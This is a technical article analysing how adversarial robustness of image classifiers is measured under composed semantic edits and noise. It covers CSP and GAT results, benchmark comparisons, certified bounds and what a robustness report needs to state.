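$$R(C)=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\;\min_{x'\in C(x_i)}\mathbf 1\big[F(x')=y_i\big],$$

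where the bracket counts 1 if the classifier F gives x′ the correct label and 0 otherwise. An image counts as correct only if no allowed picture fools the classifier. A real attack tries a limited number of pictures and misses some harmful ones, so the robust accuracy it reports is an upper limit on R(C).

A network's accuracy under an attack is an upper limit on its worst-case accuracy, and a stronger search over the same allowed images can only lower that limit. Hsiung and colleagues tested a CIFAR-10 network trained against changes with a small learned perceptual distance. It kept 41.2% accuracy under 20 steps of PGD and 30.2% under AutoAttack. Both attacks used the same noise bound, so the PGD score overstated the network's worst-case accuracy by at least 11 points.

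A score can also fall because the attacker may make more pictures. If D(x) contains everything in C(x), then

$$R(D)\le R(C).$$

The same network kept only 2.5% accuracy when CSP combined the noise with five semantic edits. The 30.2% figure is for noise alone, so each figure can be close to the true accuracy for its own set of images.

A chain that includes noise can reproduce any picture that noise alone produces, but a chain of only the other five edits cannot. Noise can brighten one pixel and darken its neighbour, which no brightness edit does. A brightness shift of 0.2, in turn, moves every colour value by 51 on the 0–255 scale, far outside a noise bound of 8. Because each of these two attacks can produce pictures that the other cannot, a network can do well against one and badly against the other.

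Random and scheduled CSP draw on the same 120 orders, so when scheduling lowers a score, the random search had missed edited images that fool the model. The effect of lengthening a sequence is harder to interpret. The full set of VCSP sequences includes every CSP order, but a given eight-edit sequence does not contain a given five-edit sequence, because it applies some edits in two weaker steps. An evaluator who has run both sequences should count an image as correct only if it survives both.

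### Published scores that can't both be tight

Nested sets can also be used to check published results. An attack that has all of another attack's options and more should never leave a higher accuracy. If it does, its search was too weak. Several results in the supplement by Hsiung and colleagues fail this check. The table compares AutoAttack with a CSP chain of hue, saturation and noise. For the GAT networks, it also gives the order of edits used in training.

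| Data and network | Accuracy under AutoAttack (%) | Accuracy under hue, saturation and noise (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50, noise-trained | 49.2 | 30.8 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50, GAT, random | 38.7 | 39.9 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50, GAT, scheduled | 41.9 | 43.5 |
| SVHN, WideResNet-34, noise-trained | 44.2 | 43.6 |
| SVHN, WideResNet-34, GAT, random | 36.9 | 47.0 |
| SVHN, WideResNet-34, GAT, scheduled | 38.2 | 48.7 |

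On SVHN, the GAT network trained with random orders was 10 points more accurate against the chain than against AutoAttack, which cut its accuracy to 36.9%. But an attacker using the chain could have applied AutoAttack's noise and left hue and saturation unchanged, so the network's worst-case accuracy against the chain is at most 36.9%.

This is probably because the chains use ordinary PGD for the noise, which Hsiung and colleagues chose for efficiency. On this SVHN network, PGD alone left 51.2% accuracy, 14 points more than AutoAttack did. The full chain of five edits and noise left 26.8%, which passes the check but may also be well above the true figure.

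An evaluator can correct part of this error without running a new attack by counting an image as robust only if the model classifies it correctly under every attack in the allowed set.

### The Bird and Bicycle contest

Mao and colleagues present striking evidence that defences can overfit to a list of attacks. They used an existing contest in which classifiers must tell birds from bicycles and attackers may change the picture without a norm bound. The two leading defences, LLR and TRADESv2, kept nearly 100% accuracy under each of the contest's warm-up attacks, which were image corruptions, rotations and shifts, and SPSA (a noise attack that estimates gradients from the classifier's outputs).

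Mao and colleagues built their sequences only from these warm-up attacks, so the defences faced only familiar kinds of change. They searched for sequences on 1,000 training images and tested them on all 250 test images. Accuracy fell to around zero for both defences. Mao and colleagues concluded that such defences severely overfit to single attacks.

The 250 images are enough to establish the drop. If a classifier gets none of 250 images right, its accuracy on similar images is below about 1.2% with 95% confidence. However, it is unclear what the attacked images still showed.

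The sequences had no overall limit, and the printed one with two full-strength layers of fog ends with SPSA noise of up to 16/255. As a simplified model, suppose each layer of fog mixes the picture with white and leaves 30% of its contrast, so two layers leave 9%. An edge with a brightness difference of 100 levels would then have a difference of 9. The noise can shift the two sides by up to 16 levels each in opposite directions, which could erase the edge or reverse it. A person might not recognise the bird after these edits either.

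This printed sequence came from a search on a hardened CIFAR-10 network, so the sequence that defeated the contest entries may have been milder. But in describing the experiment, Mao and colleagues do not mention asking people whether the pictures still showed a bird or a bicycle.

The near-zero accuracy does not show whether the attacked images are still recognisable. With two equally common classes, a classifier that answers "bird" to every blank picture is right half the time, so something must have pushed the attacked classifier towards the wrong answer on almost every image. Noise fitted to the classifier can do that even when a picture has no recognisable content.

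Relabelling the attacked pictures would help. If a share v of the errors occurred on pictures that kept their label, and the measured accuracy is a, then the accuracy after discarding the invalid errors is

$$1-v\,(1-a).$$

When a = 0, the corrected accuracy is 50% if half the errors are valid and 10% if nine in ten are. Both figures are still upper limits, because a milder attack might have fooled the classifier on some of the discarded images without destroying their content.

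The contest result shows that near-perfect scores on separate attacks don't predict the score on their combinations. Nobody checked whether the edited images still matched their labels, so it's unclear how much of the drop in score comes from the defences failing.

### Noise training and semantic edits

The CSP experiments have clearer limits and show another weakness of noise-based rankings. Training against noise made networks less robust to the five edits than ordinary training did. Under scheduled CSP, the noise-trained ResNet-50s on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet were right about half as often as the standard ones. The same happened on SVHN, where a WideResNet-34 kept 68.7% accuracy after standard training and 34.7% after noise training.

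Lower clean accuracy explains only a small part of this, since attack success rates were also higher for the noise-trained networks. Someone who expected colour shifts and small rotations would pick the wrong network if they used AutoAttack scores to choose between a standard and a noise-trained one.

The leaderboard in *CARBEN* shows the same conflict among hardened networks. It ranks them by accuracy under all five edits and noise. The top three on CIFAR-10 scored 21.7%, 6.6% and 4.9% on that test, but their order was reversed under AutoAttack, where they scored 41.9%, 56.9% and 66.1%. AutoAttack also reversed the order of the top three on ImageNet. In both cases the leader was the GAT network of Hsiung and colleagues, who had trained it on the attack that determines the ranking.

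### What a ranking of ten models can establish

To compare the rankings more broadly, Hsiung and colleagues took the top ten CIFAR-10 models on RobustBench and calculated Spearman's rank correlation. With d for the difference between a model's two ranks and n for the number of models, and without ties, it is

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}.$$

Identical rankings give 1 and opposite rankings give −1. The published correlations are 0.16, 0.36 and 0.38, but the descriptions of what they compare conflict:

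| Figure | Description in *CARBEN* | Description in the main paper |
|---|---|---|
| 0.16 | AutoAttack and the five edits | Random and scheduled order |
| 0.36 | Not given | AutoAttack and random order |
| 0.38 | AutoAttack and the edits with noise | AutoAttack and scheduled order |

The supplement doesn't repeat the comparison. The description in *CARBEN* is much more plausible for 0.16. A correlation of 0.16 between random and scheduled order would mean that the model rankings under the two versions of the attack are almost unrelated. That is hard to believe, because in the main results by Hsiung and colleagues, all twelve CIFAR-10 networks come in the same order under random and scheduled edits, apart from one tie. The other two figures probably compare AutoAttack with the full attack, in random order for 0.36 and in scheduled order for 0.38.

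The difference between 0.36 and 0.38 is negligible, since swapping two adjacent models in a ranking of ten can produce it. The usual approximation gives 95% confidence intervals of about −0.3 to 0.8 for a correlation of 0.38 and −0.5 to 0.7 for 0.16. A correlation between ten pairs of ranks must reach about 0.65 to differ from zero at the 5% level. The data are therefore consistent with anything from no relation to a fairly strong one, but not with near-perfect agreement.

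The rank correlation between AutoAttack and the five scheduled edits depends heavily on which models are compared, as published results for six other CIFAR-10 networks illustrate. Three are ResNet-50s and three are WideResNet-34s, all hardened by methods other than GAT. The correlation is −0.77 across all six, but the two rankings are identical among the ResNet-50s and exactly reversed among the WideResNets.

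Choosing only the top ten models also tends to weaken the correlation between two tests. Models at the top of a leaderboard have similar scores on the test that put them there, so small differences decide their order. Scores on the other test can also be too close to rank reliably if they are all low. Under the full scheduled attack, the three WideResNets kept 1.5%, 1.5% and 1.7% accuracy. The 0.2-point gap is 20 images out of 10,000, and the spread between runs was 0.1 to 0.2 points, so the models' ranks mean very little.

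Hsiung and colleagues are right that a noise score alone is an incomplete measure of robustness. The halved accuracy of noise-trained networks is better evidence for this than the rank correlations. A stronger ranking study would include models from the whole range of scores and rank only those whose scores differ by more than the measurement error.

### Scoring several attacks together

*MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023) tested more kinds of attack rather than longer chains. It ran nine attack types, at 20 strengths each, against 16 defended models. The attacks included several kinds of bounded noise, local distortions, colour changes and changes with a bounded LPIPS distance. Defences had improved on average, but every model did worse than random guessing under the worst attack in the collection.

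The framework from Dai and colleagues distinguishes the attacks a defender knows during training from those used in the test. With full knowledge, the two sets are the same. With partial knowledge, the test includes both known and unfamiliar attacks, and with no knowledge, the sets don't overlap. Dai and colleagues consider partial knowledge the most realistic case for image classification, since defenders know some attacks but can't list all future ones. Testing a GAT network with CSP is a full-knowledge case, because the network was trained on the same edits with the same limits.

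To compare attacks of different difficulty, they use the competitiveness ratio. For a model h and an attack P it is

$$100\times\frac{\text{accuracy of }h\text{ under }P}{\text{best accuracy that any model reaches under }P}.$$

A model that keeps 30% accuracy under an attack scores 50 if the best model keeps 60%. Scoring relative to the best model is useful for composed attacks because a long chain may be so strong that no network does well. A raw accuracy of 20% is a good result if the best known network reaches only 22%.

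Dai and colleagues estimate the best accuracy by training networks against the attack. The next table shows a rougher version of this method applied to Hsiung and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results, with the best network they tested as the reference. AWP is a training method that perturbs the network's weights as well as the images. CSP uses scheduled order throughout.

| Network | AutoAttack | Five edits | Five edits and noise | Average | Lowest |
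|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, noise-trained | 88 | 31 | 17 | 45 | 17 |
| WideResNet-34, AWP | 100 | 12 | 8 | 40 | 8 |
| ResNet-50, GAT, scheduled | 75 | 98 | 100 | 91 | 75 |

GAT wins easily here, but the average depends on which attacks are on the list. If the list held the five edits and nine noise attacks, and the networks scored on each noise attack as they do under AutoAttack, AWP would average 91 and GAT 77. The number of similar attacks doesn't affect the lowest score, but how far the evaluators increase the strength does, since the strongest setting usually determines that score.

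Dai and colleagues also measure stability, meaning how much a model's accuracy changes between attacks of similar strength. Suppose a model trained on rotations of up to 10 degrees has 60% accuracy at that limit and 54% at 12 degrees, a loss of 3 points per degree. If another model lost 15 points per degree, its score would hold only at the tested limit. Measuring stability across sequence lengths would also be useful, because a defender rarely knows how many edits an attacker will use.

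Dai and colleagues criticise *CARBEN* for relying on changes to the whole picture, such as one hue shift or one rotation. They doubt that *CARBEN* scores reflect robustness to multiple attacks in general, because attacks that adjust colours or positions pixel by pixel are stronger. The criticism is fair if a benchmark claims to cover all natural changes. But pixel-level attacks don't automatically include the simpler ones. A 10-degree rotation moves the corner pixels of a CIFAR-10 image by almost four pixels, and an attack limited to small local shifts can't reproduce that.

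Sequences fit into this framework without changes to the definitions, because each one can count as another attack on the list. But there are too many sequences to run them all, so an evaluator has to search the list, and the result is again an upper bound on the worst-case accuracy.

### Generalized adversarial training and its cost

GAT trains a network on composed attacks by solving

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb E_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{x'\in C(x)}L\big(F_\theta(x'),y\big)\Big],$$

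where θ stands for the network's weights and C(x) for the pictures that the five edits and noise can produce. For each batch, the training program chooses an order and tunes each edit with seven gradient steps to raise the loss. It then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the resulting pictures. During training, the attack doesn't stop at the first wrong label, so the network sees every edit in the chain.

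Hsiung and colleagues started from networks that already resisted noise, because training from scratch was unstable. The choice of loss also had a large effect on accuracy under attack. They compared the ordinary classification loss on attacked pictures with TRADES, which balances accuracy on clean pictures against stable output under attack. Under the five scheduled edits, the ResNet-50 had 66.0% accuracy with the ordinary loss and 40.4% with TRADES. Under the full attack, its accuracy was 18.8% and 3.7%, respectively.

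The table gives accuracies in per cent. CSP uses scheduled order, and the GAT networks trained with random orders.

| Data and network | Training | Clean | AutoAttack | Five edits | Five edits and noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | Standard | 95.2 | 0.0 | 44.2 | 0.0 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | Noise | 87.0 | 49.2 | 21.3 | 3.7 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | GAT | 82.3 | 38.7 | 66.0 | 18.8 |
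| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | Standard | 76.1 | 0.0 | 20.6 | 0.0 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | Noise | 62.4 | 28.9 | 9.0 | 2.8 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | GAT | 60.0 | 20.9 | 38.9 | 11.8 |
| SVHN, WideResNet-34 | Standard | 95.4 | 0.0 | 68.7 | 0.2 |
| SVHN, WideResNet-34 | Noise | 90.3 | 44.2 | 34.7 | 10.6 |
| SVHN, WideResNet-34 | GAT | 93.4 | 36.9 | 82.8 | 26.8 |

Compared with standard training, GAT lowers clean accuracy by 13 points on CIFAR-10, 16 on ImageNet and 2 on SVHN. Most of the drop on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet already occurs with noise training, and GAT lowers accuracy by about 5 more points on CIFAR-10 and 2 more on ImageNet. On SVHN, noise training lowers accuracy by 5 points, and GAT recovers 3 of them.

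GAT is also less resistant to noise than the noise-trained networks, with AutoAttack accuracy 7 to 11 points lower. Hsiung and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off. Training with scheduled orders reduced this accuracy gap on CIFAR-10 by about 3 points.

In return, GAT roughly triples accuracy under the five edits on CIFAR-10 and quadruples it on ImageNet. It is clearly the best of the three for someone worried about both edits and noise, but a noise-trained network is a better choice for someone who expects only faint noise.

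### GAT under longer sequences

Sun and colleagues' variable-length attack tests GAT slightly outside its training conditions, because the attack repeats edits that GAT training applies only once per picture. Sun and colleagues report that the attack gains about 15 to 20 points over CSP on ImageNet.

Chance is unlikely to explain a 15-point gap. If the GAT network classified 60% of the test images correctly, the attack success rate against it was measured on about 300 images, or 186 if the test set had only 310, as the published percentages suggest. Even with 186 images, the gap is about three standard errors.

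Still, the gap need not mean that GAT failed because it was not trained on repeated edits. VCSP divides the limits among repetitions, so most of its images are close to ones that using each edit once could produce. A better order can account for part of the gain. In Hsiung and colleagues' ImageNet tests, scheduling raised the success rate against GAT from 27.8% to 34.6% without repetition. An evaluator could separate the two effects by searching all 120 five-edit orders on the GAT network and comparing the best with the eight-edit sequence.

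The true robustness of these networks could also be lower than the VCSP scores, because the sequences came from a search on an undefended VGG19. A search on a GAT network might find a sequence that harms it more.

Sun and colleagues call GAT the most effective of the five defences they tested on ImageNet. However, each defence was tested on its own network, and the networks included a ResNet, a WideResNet and two kinds of Inception network, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the defence from that of the architecture. The CIFAR-10 experiment does not mix defences because it tested only GAT. In that experiment, robust accuracy could exceed 50% even under the longer sequences, although GAT had trained on single uses of each edit.

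### Certificates for composed edits

Attacks provide only upper limits on worst-case accuracy. A certificate provides a lower limit, by proving for an image that no allowed setting of the edits changes the label. With both, an evaluator can write

$$\text{certified accuracy}\;\le\;R(C)\;\le\;\text{accuracy under attack}.$$

If a method certifies 30% of the images and the best attack leaves 45% correct, the true robust accuracy is between those two figures. A better attack or a better proof can narrow that range.

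Randomised smoothing is one way to obtain such proofs. For brightness, the method adds a random shift to the whole picture, asks the classifier for a label, repeats this many times and returns the most common answer. Suppose the random shifts follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and the classifier gives the correct label with probability p above one half. If pixel values are not clipped, no brightness shift b can change the most common answer as long as

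$$|b|<\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p),$$

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.2 and p = 0.9, the certificate covers shifts of up to about 0.256. The proof works because an attacker's shift only moves the centre of the random shifts, and most of the distribution still overlaps with the original one.

Brightness and contrast together show how a certificate can cover many sequences at once. Without clipping, any sequence of these two edits turns a pixel x into

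$$c\,x+b$$

for some total factor c and total shift b. With CSP's limits, c stays between 0.7 and 1.3, and the shift can reach 0.26 if brightness comes first. A certificate for contrast followed by brightness with a limit of 0.2 therefore misses some pictures that the other order can make. Widening its brightness limit to 0.26 covers both orders.

The wider certificate also covers every longer sequence in which repeated edits share their limits, as long as repeated contrast factors together stay between 0.7 and 1.3. Each part of the brightness shift then grows by at most a factor of 1.3, so the total shift cannot exceed 0.26, and no such sequence can cause an error on a certified image, however long it is.

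Clipping between edits invalidates this argument, and resampling keeps repeated rotations from combining exactly into one. For a single rotation, one can prove robustness by checking a fine grid of angles and bounding how much the image changes between neighbouring angles. If the classifier withstands a change of that size at every grid point, it is robust to every angle in the range.

*TSS* (Li, Weber and colleagues, 2021) combines these ideas. It certifies edits such as blur, brightness and contrast by smoothing over their parameters, and handles rotation and scaling by sampling the parameter range and bounding the error between samples. It also certifies fixed combinations, such as rotation with brightness. Each guarantee applies only to the stated combination and limits. It does not extend to an added hue shift, or to a different order of the same edits unless the proof includes the images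 that order produces.

Grids also require much more computation when several edits need them. A grid from −10 to 10 degrees in steps of 0.01 has 2,001 angles, and combining each with 1,000 scaling factors gives about two million images to check. Smoothing also adds computation because it needs many classifier outputs for each image. Its guarantee applies to the smoothed classifier, not the original network, so an evaluator has to attack the smoothed version too in order to compare certified accuracy with accuracy under attack.

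### What a usable report has to state

A robust accuracy figure means little unless the reader knows which images the attack could produce and how thoroughly it searched them. The table gives an invented example of a report with enough detail.

| Item | Example | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Edits | Hue, rotation and brightness, with formulas; hue wraps round the colour wheel | Clipping hue instead produces different pictures |
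| Limits | ±30° on the colour wheel, ±10° of rotation, ±0.2 brightness; repeated edits share a limit | Full limits for each repetition would allow larger changes |
| Length | One to six edits, repetition allowed | It determines which sequences the attacker may use |
| Search effort | 1,000 sequences tested on 2,000 separate images; then 5 restarts and 10 gradient steps per edit | A weak search makes a classifier look more robust |
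| Training | The network trained on the same edits, once each | Familiar attacks are easier to withstand |
| Label check | Three people relabelled 100 random errors; 96 kept their label | Some errors may be reasonable answers |
| Result | 42% of 500 test images correct under attack; 80% correct without it | Readers can calculate the attack success rate |

The label check changes the example's result only slightly. The classifier got 58% of the images wrong under attack, and about 96% of those errors were valid. No longer counting the rest as errors raises robust accuracy from 42% to about 44%. If only 60 of the 100 misclassified images checked had kept their label, the corrected figure would be 65%, and the original score would have greatly understated the classifier's robustness.

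Benchmark results are most informative when they show accuracy at several levels of search effort, such as after one, two, five and ten restarts. If accuracy falls from 48% to 44%, 42% and 41.8%, more restarts probably won't change much, though another kind of search still might. If it drops by three points at every step, the last score clearly overestimates robustness. Evaluators should also run each edit alone and the noise attack alone, to catch cases like the SVHN network, where a chain was less effective than one of its parts.

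Sampling error limits how finely models can be ranked. At 50% accuracy on 500 images, the standard error is about 2.2 percentage points, so a 95% interval extends more than 4 points in each direction. Attack success rates are less precise because they exclude images that the classifier got wrong before the attack. If it initially got 300 of the 500 right, the standard error at a 50% success rate is 2.9 points.

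Two models tested on the same images can be compared more precisely, because they often fail on the same ones. Let b be the number of images that only the first model gets right and c the number that only the second gets right, out of n. The standard error of the difference in accuracy is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\,b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}.$$

If two models are tested on the same 500 images, and under attack 30 are classified correctly only by the first model and 15 only by the second, the first model leads by 3 points with a standard error of 1.3 points. Treating the two scores as independent would give a standard error of about 3.2 points at 50% accuracy, too large to distinguish the models. If a benchmark publishes the result for every image, readers can make this calculation themselves and combine several attacks into one tighter upper limit on robust accuracy.
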